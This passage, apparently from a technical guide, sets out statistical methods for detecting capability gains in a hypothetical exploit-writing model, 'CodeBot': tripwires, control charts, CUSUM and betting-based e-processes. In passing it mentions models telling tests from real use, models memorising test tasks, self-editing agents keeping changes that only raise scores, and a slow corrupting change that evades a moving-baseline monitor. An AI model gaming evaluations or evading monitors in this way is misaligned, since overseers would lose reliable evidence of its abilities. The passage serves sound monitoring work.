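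The theory cannot place tasks that have never been solved on its scale, because their estimated difficulty goes to infinity. The developer has to judge their difficulty in other ways, such as by how long specialists take or whether a stronger model succeeds. A task may also be unsolved only because it has been tried too few times. After ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. After a hundred failures in a hundred attempts, it could be about 3%. The task may also be broken. Hofmann and colleagues found that many of the items that separated models poorly had wrong answers in the key, so every hard task needs a reference solution that passes the task's scoring.

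The calculations so far assume that CodeBot has a 20% chance of solving each of the 100 tasks. A more realistic set with the same average might have 10 tasks at 90%, 30 at 30%, 20 at 10% and 40 that CodeBot has practically no chance of solving (say 0.1% each). The easy tasks are there to show when the test itself has broken. After a one-unit gain, the score would rise by about 10 points on this mixed set and 20 on the uniform set, so including so many hard tasks makes the test much less sensitive to small gains. After a three-unit gain, though, the score would be 83 on the uniform set, leaving little room to measure further gains, and 51 on the mixed set. The right mixture depends on whether the developer is more worried about many small gains or one large jump.

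Some tests choose each task based on the model's answers so far, which keeps the difficulty close to the model's level. However, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) found in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that picking tasks uniformly at random sometimes worked better.

### Partial credit and saturation

Partial credit can make a task useful before any version of the model solves it. Suppose each of CodeBot's 40 hardest tasks has four milestones, one for each step of exploit writing. The baseline version reaches 45 of the 160 milestones and a new checkpoint reaches 80. Neither solves any of the tasks, so the ordinary score is the same, but the new checkpoint is closer to solving them.

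The developer should report the two scores separately. The tripwire of 30 counts complete solutions, and a model may reach many early milestones without getting past the last defence. A model also tends to reach or miss milestones within one task together, so 160 milestones provide much less evidence than 160 separate tasks. For tests with fixed answers, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* offers another kind of graded credit, with a statistical model that uses probabilities as well as right and wrong answers.

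A test saturates when the model solves nearly everything it could plausibly solve, so its score no longer rises as the model improves. Two warning signs are that the model always succeeds or always fails on most tasks, and that its score stays flat while its score on the full evaluation keeps rising. Hofmann and colleagues measured saturation by checking how closely scores follow the order of a model's checkpoints during training. This works for a training run in which ability is growing, but a flat score between two updates of CodeBot may just mean that its ability didn't change.

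A test can saturate for some models before others. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that the share of items with almost no information was largest for the weakest and the strongest models. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, recommends trying shortened tests on newly released models and refreshing the tests when they no longer separate those models well. For CodeBot, it would be wise to add harder tasks while the old ones still work, so that both sets can run together for a while.

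### Freezing the test, and what happened with ChatGPT in 2023

Once the tasks are good enough, the developer freezes them along with everything else that can affect the score: prompts, tools, thinking time, output limits, the number of attempts and the scoring program. If a language model does the scoring, its version must stay fixed too, because a change in the scoring model can change the results even when the tested model stays the same.

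A test can measure the wrong thing even if its questions never change. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In their first results, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

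Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology) that all 500 numbers in the study were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. In most cases neither version checked the divisors. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the model's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the study showed a loss of capability.

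The final version of the study added 500 randomly chosen composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. If its results on the primes were the same as before, the March version would have got about 70% of these composites right, and the June version nearly all of them. Random composites are often even or divisible by 3 or 5, so they are easier to recognise than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor used. The March version therefore probably did have a modest ability to tell easy composites from primes, and the June version, which scored no better than chance, wasn't using it.

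The June version may still have had the capability. It tended to ignore the instruction to think step by step, and in a talk that October Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability. The prompt also mattered in another of the study's tasks, counting "happy numbers" (a class of whole numbers defined by the squares of their digits). GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the step-by-step instruction but rose from 27.0% to 32.0% without it. A developer whose test used only one of these prompts would have seen either a large drop or a slight gain, depending on the prompt.

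The programming results are more worrying for monitoring dangerous gains. Chen and colleagues gave the models 50 programming problems and sent the complete responses to an automatic checker. GPT-4's success rate fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the rate instead rose from 52% to 70%. That gain of nine problems could be partly luck, but a canary test with the original scoring would have shown a large loss when the model may have improved.

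Formatting can produce false gains as well. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8% on a test in which it searched Wikipedia to answer questions. In at least one case, the March version had found the right answer, but the surrounding software could not read it.

CodeBot's developer can guard against all this with fairly little effort. Some of the tasks that ask for a flaw should contain none, so that claiming a flaw every time doesn't raise the score. The scoring program should extract the code before running it, and should record formatting errors and refusals separately from failures. The developer should also keep the result of every task, because many answers can change even when the overall score changes little. On a medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by about 4 points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

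### Running the test with a fixed and a refreshed set-up

People keep finding better ways to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's framework calls for testing at the highest-capability settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and a version of the model that rarely refuses for safety reasons. If the developer improves this set-up every month, it can't tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the set-up, but a test that never changes increasingly underestimates what a capable user can do.

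The answer is to run the test both ways. Suppose a new public scaffold appears in the same month as a new CodeBot checkpoint, and the developer gets these results, leaving chance variation aside:

| | Original set-up | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline version | 20 | 27 |
| New checkpoint | 24 | 38 |

The new checkpoint adds 4 points with the original set-up, and the scaffold adds 7 points on the baseline version. Together they add 18 points, 7 more than the sum of their separate effects, because the new checkpoint makes better use of the scaffold.

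The fixed run scored 24, below the tripwire of 30. The refreshed run needs its own tripwire, because the original one included a 10-point allowance for outsiders with better methods. The new scaffold accounts for 7 of those points on the baseline version, which leaves 3, so the refreshed tripwire is 55 − 6 − 3 − 9 = 37. The refreshed run scored 38, which exceeds it. Only the refreshed run detects this, but the developer also needs the fixed run to tell how much of the rise came from the checkpoint.

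### Systems that remember

If CodeBot saves memories and skill files, different users have different systems. The developer should test a clean copy, with the current weights and tools but no saved memories or skill files, as well as copies with those accumulated in real use. A higher score from the clean copy suggests a change in the parts all users share, while a rise only in the other copies suggests that the saved material is responsible.

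Choosing which memories to load is difficult. If one in a thousand users' memory stores contains a working attack procedure, a random sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. The developer should add stores from the users who do the most security work, within applicable privacy rules, because the most capable copy matters more here than the average one. Some of what turns up will be specific knowledge, such as an access key, which Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish from capabilities. A stolen key could let CodeBot into one server without making it better at breaking into others.

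Pacchiardi and colleagues propose pausing the system's learning at regular intervals to test it. For CodeBot, this means copying the store, switching off writing and starting every task from the same copy. Otherwise, a skill file saved during the third task could help with the fourth, and the score would depend on the order of the tasks.

### Contamination and the price of rotating tasks

As Barez warned, a model that learns from use may also learn to pass its tests. Stephanie Chan raises the same concern in her slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?* The training pipeline treats the 100 conversations in a canary run like any others unless someone has marked them. Suppose CodeBot memorises solutions to 12 of the 80 tasks it used to fail. Its score rises from 20 to 32 and sets off the tripwire, though its ability is unchanged. The developer spends three weeks of specialists'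 time on a false alarm and can no longer use those 12 tasks to detect a real gain.

Testing a separate copy and then discarding it prevents this only if the copy's logs never reach the training data. The developer can check for such a leak by planting an invented fact in the test traffic and asking later checkpoints about it. However, a separate channel may make the test easier to recognise. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

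Keeping the tasks private reduces the risk that the model has learned from published solutions. Chen and colleagues addressed the same risk by using the 50 newest problems of one kind from a programming website. But the model still processes a private task in every run, so the task also needs to be excluded from its training data.

The developer can also rotate tasks, replacing some before they have had much exposure. A new set is rarely exactly as hard as the old one, so exam boards use parallel forms, which are versions of a test that share some items. Suppose Forms A and B of the canary test share 30 tasks and each have 70 of their own. Last month's version of CodeBot solved 20 tasks on Form A, including 6 of the shared ones. This month's version solved 27 on Form B, also including 6 of the shared ones. The 7 extra successes all come from the new tasks, which suggests that these are easier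 than the ones they replaced.

It is only a suggestion, because chance alone typically moves a score on 30 such tasks by about 7 percentage points. Item response theory can use the shared tasks more efficiently. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues note that its ability estimates stay on a common scale when models answer different subsets of tasks. But the scale still depends on tasks whose difficulty the developer already knows.

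AI developers can retest an old model unchanged, which exam boards can't do with a past candidate. If the developer runs CodeBot's baseline checkpoint on Form B ten times, it can estimate the checkpoint's expected score to within about 1.3 tasks. These extra runs require the old tools and memory as well as the weights.

Shared tasks are still useful because they can reveal leaks. If the baseline version solves about 20% of both the shared and the fresh tasks, but a new checkpoint solves 15 of the 30 shared tasks and only 14 of the 70 fresh ones, memorisation is a much more likely explanation than a general gain.

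Each new form also needs its own danger threshold. The developer found the threshold of 55 by running several models through Form A, and has to run them through Form B to find the equivalent. If the developer links each form only to the one before, errors accumulate. With an independent error of 1.3 tasks at each link, a year of monthly replacements would add up to an error of about 4.5 tasks, half of the tripwire's allowance for measurement error. The developer can avoid this by running every new form on the same saved baseline checkpoint.

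## Testing again and again without drowning in false alarms

A canary test that works well once can produce too many false alarms when it is repeated. Suppose CodeBot's developer runs the 100 tasks every day, with the threshold set so that an unchanged model sets off an alarm in 5% of runs. After thirty independent runs, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 79%. The tripwire of 30 tasks has a false-alarm probability of only 1.1% per run, but with 144 checkpoints a month the chance of at least one false alarm is again about 80%, and each one would take up three weeks of specialists' time.

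Programs that decide for themselves which changes to keep have the same problem. *PACE: Anytime-Valid Acceptance Tests for Self-Evolving Agents* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep any change that raises their score on the same 40 questions. When no real improvement was available, the models kept 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72 to 100% of these did not raise the score on 120 new questions.

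### Stricter limits and control charts

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. With thirty tests, each test is allowed a 0.17% chance instead of 5%. CodeBot must then solve 33 tasks rather than 28 to set off the alarm, and a single run has only a 29% chance of detecting a rise in its success rate from 20% to 30%, down from 70%.

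The developer also has to know in advance how many tests there will be. One way to avoid this is to give each new test a smaller share of a fixed total. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, makes the k-th update's share proportional to 1/k², so the total stays finite however many updates follow. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses shrinking shares for agents that edit themselves. But if the total is 5%, the 144th share is about 1.5 in a million, and CodeBot would have to solve 41 of the 100 tasks to set off the alarm.

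Factories have long used control charts for repeated measurements. The chart raises an alarm when a new result lies more than a chosen number of standard deviations from the average of past results. CodeBot's average is 20 tasks and its standard deviation is 4, so with the usual three standard deviations the alarm sounds above 32. Only gains matter here, so the chart needs no lower limit. An unchanged CodeBot reaches 33 in about 0.16% of runs, which means a false alarm every 645 days on average. This interval is called the average run length.

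This kind of chart tests each run separately. If CodeBot scores 29, 31, 30 and 32 on successive days, the alarm does not go off, even though an unchanged model would score at least 29 four times in a row only about once in six million attempts.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, collects small excesses until they amount to something. Let x<sub>t</sub> be 1 if CodeBot solves item t and 0 if it fails. Starting from S<sub>0</sub> = 0, the developer calculates

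S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + x<sub>t</sub> − k)

and raises an alarm when S<sub>t</sub> reaches a limit h. The reference value k lies between the baseline rate and the rate the developer wants to detect. With k = 0.25, a solved task adds 0.75 and a failure subtracts 0.25. The sum therefore tends downwards when CodeBot solves 20% of tasks and upwards when it solves 30%.

Taking the larger of zero and the new sum keeps the sum from falling below zero. Otherwise, months of ordinary results would build up a large negative sum, which a real gain would have to cancel before the alarm could sound.

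The table compares the control chart with a CUSUM whose limit is 13. It assumes that there are 100 independent tasks a day and that the CUSUM is at zero when the gain occurs.

| | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Average run length to a false alarm | 645 days | 622 days |
| Average detection delay after a rise to 30% | 3.5 days | 2.3 days |
| Average detection delay after a rise to 25% | 22 days | 9.4 days |

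The CUSUM detects both gains faster, and its advantage is greater for the smaller one. The average time to a false alarm is 622 days, and the chance of one in the first thirty days is about 5%.

A higher limit makes false alarms much rarer and detection only slightly slower. Raising h from 13 to 15 triples the average run length, to about 1,920 days, while the delay in detecting a rise to 30% grows only from 2.3 days to 2.7. This is because average run length grows exponentially with the limit, while the delay grows roughly in proportion to it. A developer who can tolerate a slightly later alarm should therefore usually choose the higher limit.

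*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed language models in this way, with sequential alarms. The method can track a refusal rate or an error rate as easily as a capability score. However, the figures in the table hold only if the results are independent and the baseline is known exactly.

### Evidence as a bet

Another approach treats testing as gambling. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to refute, is that CodeBot still solves at most 20% of tasks. The developer starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on each item that CodeBot will solve it. After item t, the wealth becomes

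W<sub>t</sub> = W<sub>t−1</sub> × (1 + λ(x<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>))

Here p<sub>0</sub> is the baseline rate of 0.2 and λ is the size of the bet, which must be small enough to keep the wealth positive. If CodeBot's true rate is 20%, then x<sub>t</sub> − p<sub>0</sub> averages zero and the game is fair. Large wealth is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis. The developer raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

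Wealth of this kind is an e-process, a running measure of evidence. If the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 whenever the developer stops, and by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Suppose a gambler had a 10% chance of reaching 20 and always stopped there. The gambler's average final wealth would be at least 2, double the starting amount, which is impossible in a fair game. Because the limit covers the entire future, the developer can check the wealth after every item and stop at any time.

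If CodeBot's true rate has risen to 0.3, the best bet is the one that makes the logarithm of the wealth grow fastest. It is λ = (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.625. A pass then multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a failure multiplies it by 0.875. The average growth per item is

0.3 × ln 1.5 + 0.7 × ln 0.875 ≈ 0.0282

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, the wealth takes about 106 items on average to reach 20, but individual sequences vary by about 90 items either way.

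*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) distinguishes between a test's validity and its speed. Any bet fixed before the result comes in keeps false alarms below 5%, but a bad one may never detect anything. If the developer bets as though CodeBot's rate had jumped to 50%, a pass multiplies the wealth by 2.5 and a failure by 0.625. At a true rate of 30%, the wealth shrinks by about 5% per item, and the alarm will probably never sound. It is safer to divide the initial wealth among several bets and add up the results. Dividing it into five equal parts delays the alarm by at most about 57 items on average, compared with putting it all on the best bet.

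The figure of 106 items also applies only if the gain was present from the first item. If CodeBot first produces 1,000 results at its old rate, the wealth typically falls to less than a hundred-billionth of its starting value. If the rate then rises to 30%, it would take about 1,020 more items for the wealth to reach 20.

The solution is to start a new bet at every item and keep all the bets running. In *E-detectors* (2022), Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo build alarms this way. Using the largest wealth among the bets gives a form of CUSUM, and adding up the wealth of all the bets gives another classical method, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. The developer does not need to store every bet, because the calculation needs only a constant amount of memory and computation, according to the review *Sequential change-point detection* (2022).

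The guarantee is different, though, because it sets a minimum for the average number of items tested before a false alarm. If the developer raises an alarm when the largest wealth reaches 20, that minimum is 20 items, which is too low to be useful to someone who tests 100 a day. At that rate, a limit of 3,000 guarantees an average of at least thirty days. A single e-process therefore suits a question with a clear starting point, such as whether today's checkpoint is better than the baseline. To monitor a continuing stream of checkpoints, the developer needs a method that restarts.

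### A null hypothesis that allows some change

Almost every update changes a model a little. If the null hypothesis is that CodeBot solves at most 20% of tasks, a long enough test will reject it when the true rate is 20.5%, even though a half-point increase wouldn't justify calling in specialists. The developer should therefore decide how large an increase is harmless and include it in the null hypothesis.

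Suppose the developer tolerates rates up to 25%, so p<sub>0</sub> is now 0.25. Detecting a rise to 30% then takes about 468 items with the best bet, rather than 106. Detecting a rise to 35% takes about 121. The tolerance mainly slows detection of rises to just above 25%, which is acceptable if the developer chose that limit with the danger threshold in mind.

The choice of tolerance can change the verdict on an update. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) examined four pairs of successive models, including Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, on thousands of multiple-choice questions. For all four pairs, the correct verdict was that accuracy had improved if the tolerance was 2 percentage points, but that the change was negligible if it was 10.

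Their method is also useful for safety work because it requires evidence for each verdict, whether it declares an update improved, worsened or negligible. In an ordinary test, a missing alarm can mean either that the capability has not changed or that there is too little data. CodeBot's developer can tell which by running a second bet against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 30%. If the true rate is still 20%, this bet reaches a wealth of 20 after about 116 items. The developer then has evidence that the rate is below 30%, which is more useful before a release than the absence of an alarm.

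### The behavioural shift test

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, applied testing by betting to language models and added a tolerance. Their test needs no access to the weights, so an outside auditor could run it. It works as follows:

1. The auditor gives the same prompts to the baseline model and the current model.
2. A scoring function gives every answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is.
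3. A small neural network, φ, trained only on earlier batches, looks for a pattern that separates the two models' scores.
4. For each prompt, the auditor multiplies the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e<sup>ε</sup>, where b and b′ are the scores of the baseline and current models.
5. The auditor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

Dividing by e<sup>ε</sup>, where ε is the tolerance, slightly reduces the wealth at each step, so the bet can be expected to increase the wealth only if the two sets of scores differ by more than ε. The auditor doesn't have to specify in advance what kind of difference to look for, since the network learns it.

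In the first case study, on toxicity, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten checkpoints of each. With the tolerance set to zero and 2,000 prompts, the test detected even the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, and it detected the more altered ones sooner. When they compared a model with itself, fewer than 5% of the tests raised a false alarm.

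They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks. When they set the tolerance to the difference that new sampling settings cause, the test caught all five versions every time. When they set it as high as the difference between the original model and a version trained to refuse less, the test generally raised no alarm. The most toxic model was one trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, not the one trained to refuse less. An auditor who tested only the updates that looked risky could easily have missed it.

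The second case study, on translation, is closer to capability monitoring. The tolerance was the difference between Llama 3 with a simple prompt and Llama 3 with worked examples in its prompt. The test compared Llama 3 with Aya 23, a stronger translator, and detected the difference in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 samples. Setting the tolerance by the effect of better prompting is sensible, but the comparison was easy because worked examples raised the average translation score from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya 23 scored 0.297.

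Most detections took a few hundred prompts, which is practical for a test at every update. However, CodeBot's developer would have to change the test, because it reacts to losses as well as gains and its tolerance is hard to translate into a danger threshold. A tolerance of 0.0072, for example, is a distance that depends on the network and on how much data it was trained on. For tasks that CodeBot either solves or fails, a bet on the pass rate alone is simpler, and its tolerance is in percentage points.

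### Newer tests for model updates

Several methods from 2026 compare an old version with a new one on the same items. Items that both versions solve, or both fail, don't show which is better, so PACE (unrelated to the benchmark-shortening method of the same name) bets only on items where the two differ. With its default settings, each win for the new version multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it, so eight wins in a row are enough to conclude at the 5% level that the new version is better. When ZayxShawn hid one real improvement among useless changes, PACE kept it and rejected the rest. Keeping every change that raised the score led to 30 to 42% false acceptances.

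When the available improvement was smaller, about 18 percentage points, PACE secured only 14 points, while the careless rule secured all 18. For a self-improving agent, that is a reasonable trade-off for avoiding useless changes. For a developer monitoring a dangerous capability, missing a gain is the more serious error, so a limit of 20 may be too strict. PACE also limits the error for each change separately, so with 144 unchanged checkpoints a month, a 5% limit would still allow up to seven false alarms on average.

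Balachandran's method, DISCERN, addresses this with its shrinking shares. In more than 14,000 simulated audits covering 785 pairs of models, it raised no false alarms and detected 98.6% of the regressions it was meant to find. DISCERN looks for losses, so a developer watching for gains would have to swap the roles of the old and new versions. The shrinking shares increase the number of test items only moderately if the test can run for as long as necessary. With a total of 5%, the wealth limit would rise from about 33 for the first update to about 680,000 for the 144th, but the test would need only about four times as many items.

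The comparison with the fixed baseline is still needed even when every verdict is correct. DISCERN could correctly certify that each of ten updates changed a capability by less than 2 points, while the capability rose by nearly 20 points in total.

### What breaks the guarantees

Reusing the same tasks can cause a false alarm. Suppose a new checkpoint is no better than the baseline in general but happens to solve 26 of the 100 tasks. If its answers involve no randomness, it will solve the same 26 every day. The first run legitimately multiplies the wealth by about 1.9. But if the developer counts each repetition as new evidence, the wealth reaches 27 on the fifth day and sets off the alarm. Repeating a task provides new information only if the model's answers vary, and even then only about the tasks in the set.

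Rerunning only some of the items is worse. If the developer retries each failure once in case it was a technical glitch, an unchanged CodeBot's pass rate rises from 20% to 36%. Balachandran makes a similar point about labelling, that the decision to check an item must not depend on how it turned out.

**Correlated results.** Suppose the 100 tasks come in twenty groups of five, the tasks in each group concern the same program, and CodeBot solves either all five or none. The average score is still 20, but an unchanged CodeBot now reaches the tripwire in about 20% of runs rather than 1%. The betting game is also no longer fair, because each group multiplies the wealth by 1.93 on average. The developer can restore the guarantee by treating each group as a single item.

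If the developer watches ten capabilities with a 5% false-alarm limit for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% if the results are independent. Raising each wealth limit from 20 to 200 reduces that chance to 5% or less, whether or not the results are independent. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% then takes about 188 items rather than 106.

When testing hundreds of behaviours, developers often control the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to propose possible differences between two versions, tests them on fresh data, and controls the false discovery rate at 5%. This seems right for deciding which of many minor findings to investigate. Separate limits are better for the few capabilities with a danger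 threshold, because the number of harmless findings should not affect how easily the exploit-writing alarm goes off.

The baseline of 20 out of 100 comes from a sample, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 29% (at 95% confidence). If it were 25%, CodeBot's wealth would slowly rise and set off the alarm after about 2,500 items on average, even though nothing had changed. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model learned from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong, so an alarm that compares reality with that single estimate is uninformative. The paper instead uses a range of plausible values and allows only bets that are fair for every value in it.

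For CodeBot, this means betting against the top of the baseline's range. With 100 baseline attempts, that makes p<sub>0</sub> 0.29, and detecting a rise to 35% takes about 380 items. With 1,000 attempts, the range narrows, p<sub>0</sub> falls to about 0.226, and detecting the same rise takes about 76 items. Running the old checkpoint ten times instead of once therefore saves more than 300 items at each later detection. The small chance that the true baseline lies above the range adds to the false-alarm probability.

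Some methods work with much less data. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested monitors that learn what to look for and found that 30 reference examples were enough to control false alarms. However, they prove this control only in the limit, as the size of the reference set approaches infinity.

**Gradual change.** Letting the baseline follow the model prevents constant alarms over harmless improvement, but slow harmful changes can then go undetected. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) tested fixed and moving baselines on simulated groups of AI agents that learned from one another. A chart with a fixed baseline kept flagging their normal learning. A chart based on the previous 200 steps did not, and it also detected an agent that began giving corrupted answers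 over 10 steps. When the agent made the same change over 800 steps, the limits moved with it and the chart mostly missed the attack. Helm and colleagues conjecture that this trade-off applies to every monitor.

The checkpoints that each add 0.1 points to CodeBot's success rate, together about half a point a day, are a slow change of this kind. On a control chart based on the last thirty days, scores would be only about 8 points above the average, short of the alarm limit of at least 12 points above it. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline and a limit of 13 would raise the alarm by the eighteenth day more than half the time, while the true rate was still below 30%. For dangerous capabilities, this earlier warning justifies some alarms about harmless learning.

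### When a plain CUSUM is the better choice

A plain CUSUM suits a developer who knows the baseline well, tests a steady stream of independent items and has decided what size of gain matters. Betting tests are valid under weaker assumptions, but they take longer to detect a gain. Restarting CodeBot's bet at every item, with a wealth limit of 1,100, is almost the same test as the CUSUM with a limit of 13. The general guarantee for this test is an average of at least 1,100 items, or 11 days, before a false alarm, whereas the exact calculation for independent items gave 622 days. To guarantee 622 days without that calculation, the developer would need a much higher limit, and detecting a rise to 30% would take about 380 items rather than 227.

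The advantage depends on an accurate baseline. If the old checkpoint's true rate is 22% rather than 20%, the CUSUM's average run length falls from 622 days to about 75. The developer can largely prevent this by running the old checkpoint on the canary tasks 50 times, which estimates its average rate on them to within about 1.1 points. This takes much less work than one unnecessary full evaluation.

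An e-process is better for a single decision with a strict error limit, such as whether to release a particular checkpoint. It also suits an outside auditor who wants to stop as soon as the evidence is clear, or who knows the baseline only as a range. CodeBot's developer can run a CUSUM across all checkpoints and a separate e-process for each major update, but the combined number of false alarms must then stay within what the specialists can handle.

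## How many test items, how often, and at what cost

CodeBot's canary test has had 100 tasks so far only because 100 is a round number. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, one run catches a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% about 70% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how small a gain the developer needs to detect, how soon, and what the runs cost.

### The sample-size formula

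Suppose the developer gives the old version and the new one separate sets of n items. If their true success rates are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, each version needs

n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub>)²

The value of z<sub>α</sub> depends on the permitted chance of a false alarm, and z<sub>β</sub> on the power. The test is one-sided because only gains matter here. At a 5% level and 80% power, the two values are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is about 6.18.

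Detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 30% requires 6.18 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 229 items per version. Detecting a rise to 25% requires 6.18 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 860. Halving the rise nearly quadruples the number of items because the formula divides by the square of the rise. If the developer runs the saved baseline version often enough to know its success rate almost exactly, each new version needs only about 110 items for the larger rise and 420 for the smaller one.

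Good tasks are expensive to write, so it is tempting to run the same ones several times instead. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a version of the formula that shows how far this helps:

n = (z<sub>α/2</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/K<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/K<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

It uses α/2 because the difference can go in either direction. δ is the difference to detect, σ² is the chance variation in a model's answers to the same question, K is the number of answers per question, and ω² measures how much the gap between the two models varies from question to question. More answers per question shrink only the σ² terms. In the paper's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would lower it only to 6.6.

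*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of language models editing program files, shows that repeating the same tasks can add little information. It ran 36 tasks 13 times each, for 468 comparisons per model. Results on the same task were so alike that these gave only as much information as 38 to 195 independent comparisons, depending on the model and the measure. For one model, the study could not have detected or ruled out even an effect of 27.6 points. The developer can't know these variances in advance, so *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends estimating them from a small pilot and then adding a margin.

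*Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against another shortcut, setting the model's temperature (which controls how random its answers are) to zero, because doing so triples the variation between questions in one of its examples. It could also hide a gain. If CodeBot's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 40%, it may still fail every run at temperature zero, so the score would miss the improvement.

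### Giving both versions the same items

If both versions attempt the same items, only their disagreements count. When they differ on a share d of the items, the number needed is

n = (z<sub>α</sub> + z<sub>β</sub>)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

For a 5-point rise and 10% disagreement, this gives about 240 items, compared with 860 for each version without pairing. In a typical run, the new version would correctly answer 18 items that the old one got wrong, and miss 6 that the old one got right. As *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out, the smallest detectable difference therefore depends on which two versions are compared as well as on the number of items.

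A 10% disagreement rate is optimistic for CodeBot. On the mixed set described earlier, where most tasks are either easy or nearly impossible, two runs of the same version would differ on about 18% of tasks by chance. At 20% disagreement, detecting a 5-point rise takes about 490 items. At 35%, the rate expected if the two versions' results were unrelated, it takes 860, the same number as without pairing.

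Balachandran extends this idea. If two versions give the same answer to all but 1% of inputs, their accuracy can differ by at most 1 point, so no answers need marking. In the tests of DISCERN, 56% of harmless updates passed without any marking. Where marking was necessary, the method used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling randomly chosen inputs. It works well for multiple-choice questions, but two exploit programs are hardly ever identical, and the guarantee does not cover open-ended answers scored by a judge model.

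### When the model never succeeds

A model with success rate p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if CodeBot fails all 300 attempts, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%.

That may not be reassuring, because an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt who tries 100 times succeeds at least once 63% of the time. To be confident that this attacker's overall chance is below 5%, the developer would need to see nearly 6,000 attempts without a success. The rule also limits only the average success rate across all the tasks tested. If the 300 attempts were spread over 40 tasks, CodeBot could still solve one of them 30% of the time.

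A baseline score of zero is still useful, because a single success stands out. If the baseline version of CodeBot solves each of 20 tasks 0.1% of the time, an unchanged CodeBot will solve at least one of them in only 2% of runs. A version that solves each task 10% of the time will solve at least one in 88% of runs.

### How long a gain goes unnoticed

Suppose the developer tests every I days and each test detects a certain gain with probability b. The gain arrives at a random moment between two tests, so the wait for the first test averages I/2 days. The developer needs 1/b tests on average, which adds 1/b − 1 further intervals. The mean delay is therefore

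I/2 + I(1/b − 1) = I(1/b − 1/2)

With weekly tests at 80% power, the average delay before a gain is noticed is 7 × (1.25 − 0.5), or 5.25 days. This assumes that each test uses fresh items, since a test that missed the gain once is likely to miss it again with the same items. But one gain in five goes unnoticed for more than a week, which is all the time the tripwire calculation allowed for noticing a rise, and one in 25 for more than two weeks.

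The formula also helps a developer choose between many small tests and a few large ones. In the table, the developer has 700 attempts a week and sets both alarm limits to give about one false alarm every 20 months.

| CodeBot's success rate rises from 20% to | Mean delay, 100 tasks a day | Mean delay, 700 tasks once a week |
|---|---|---|
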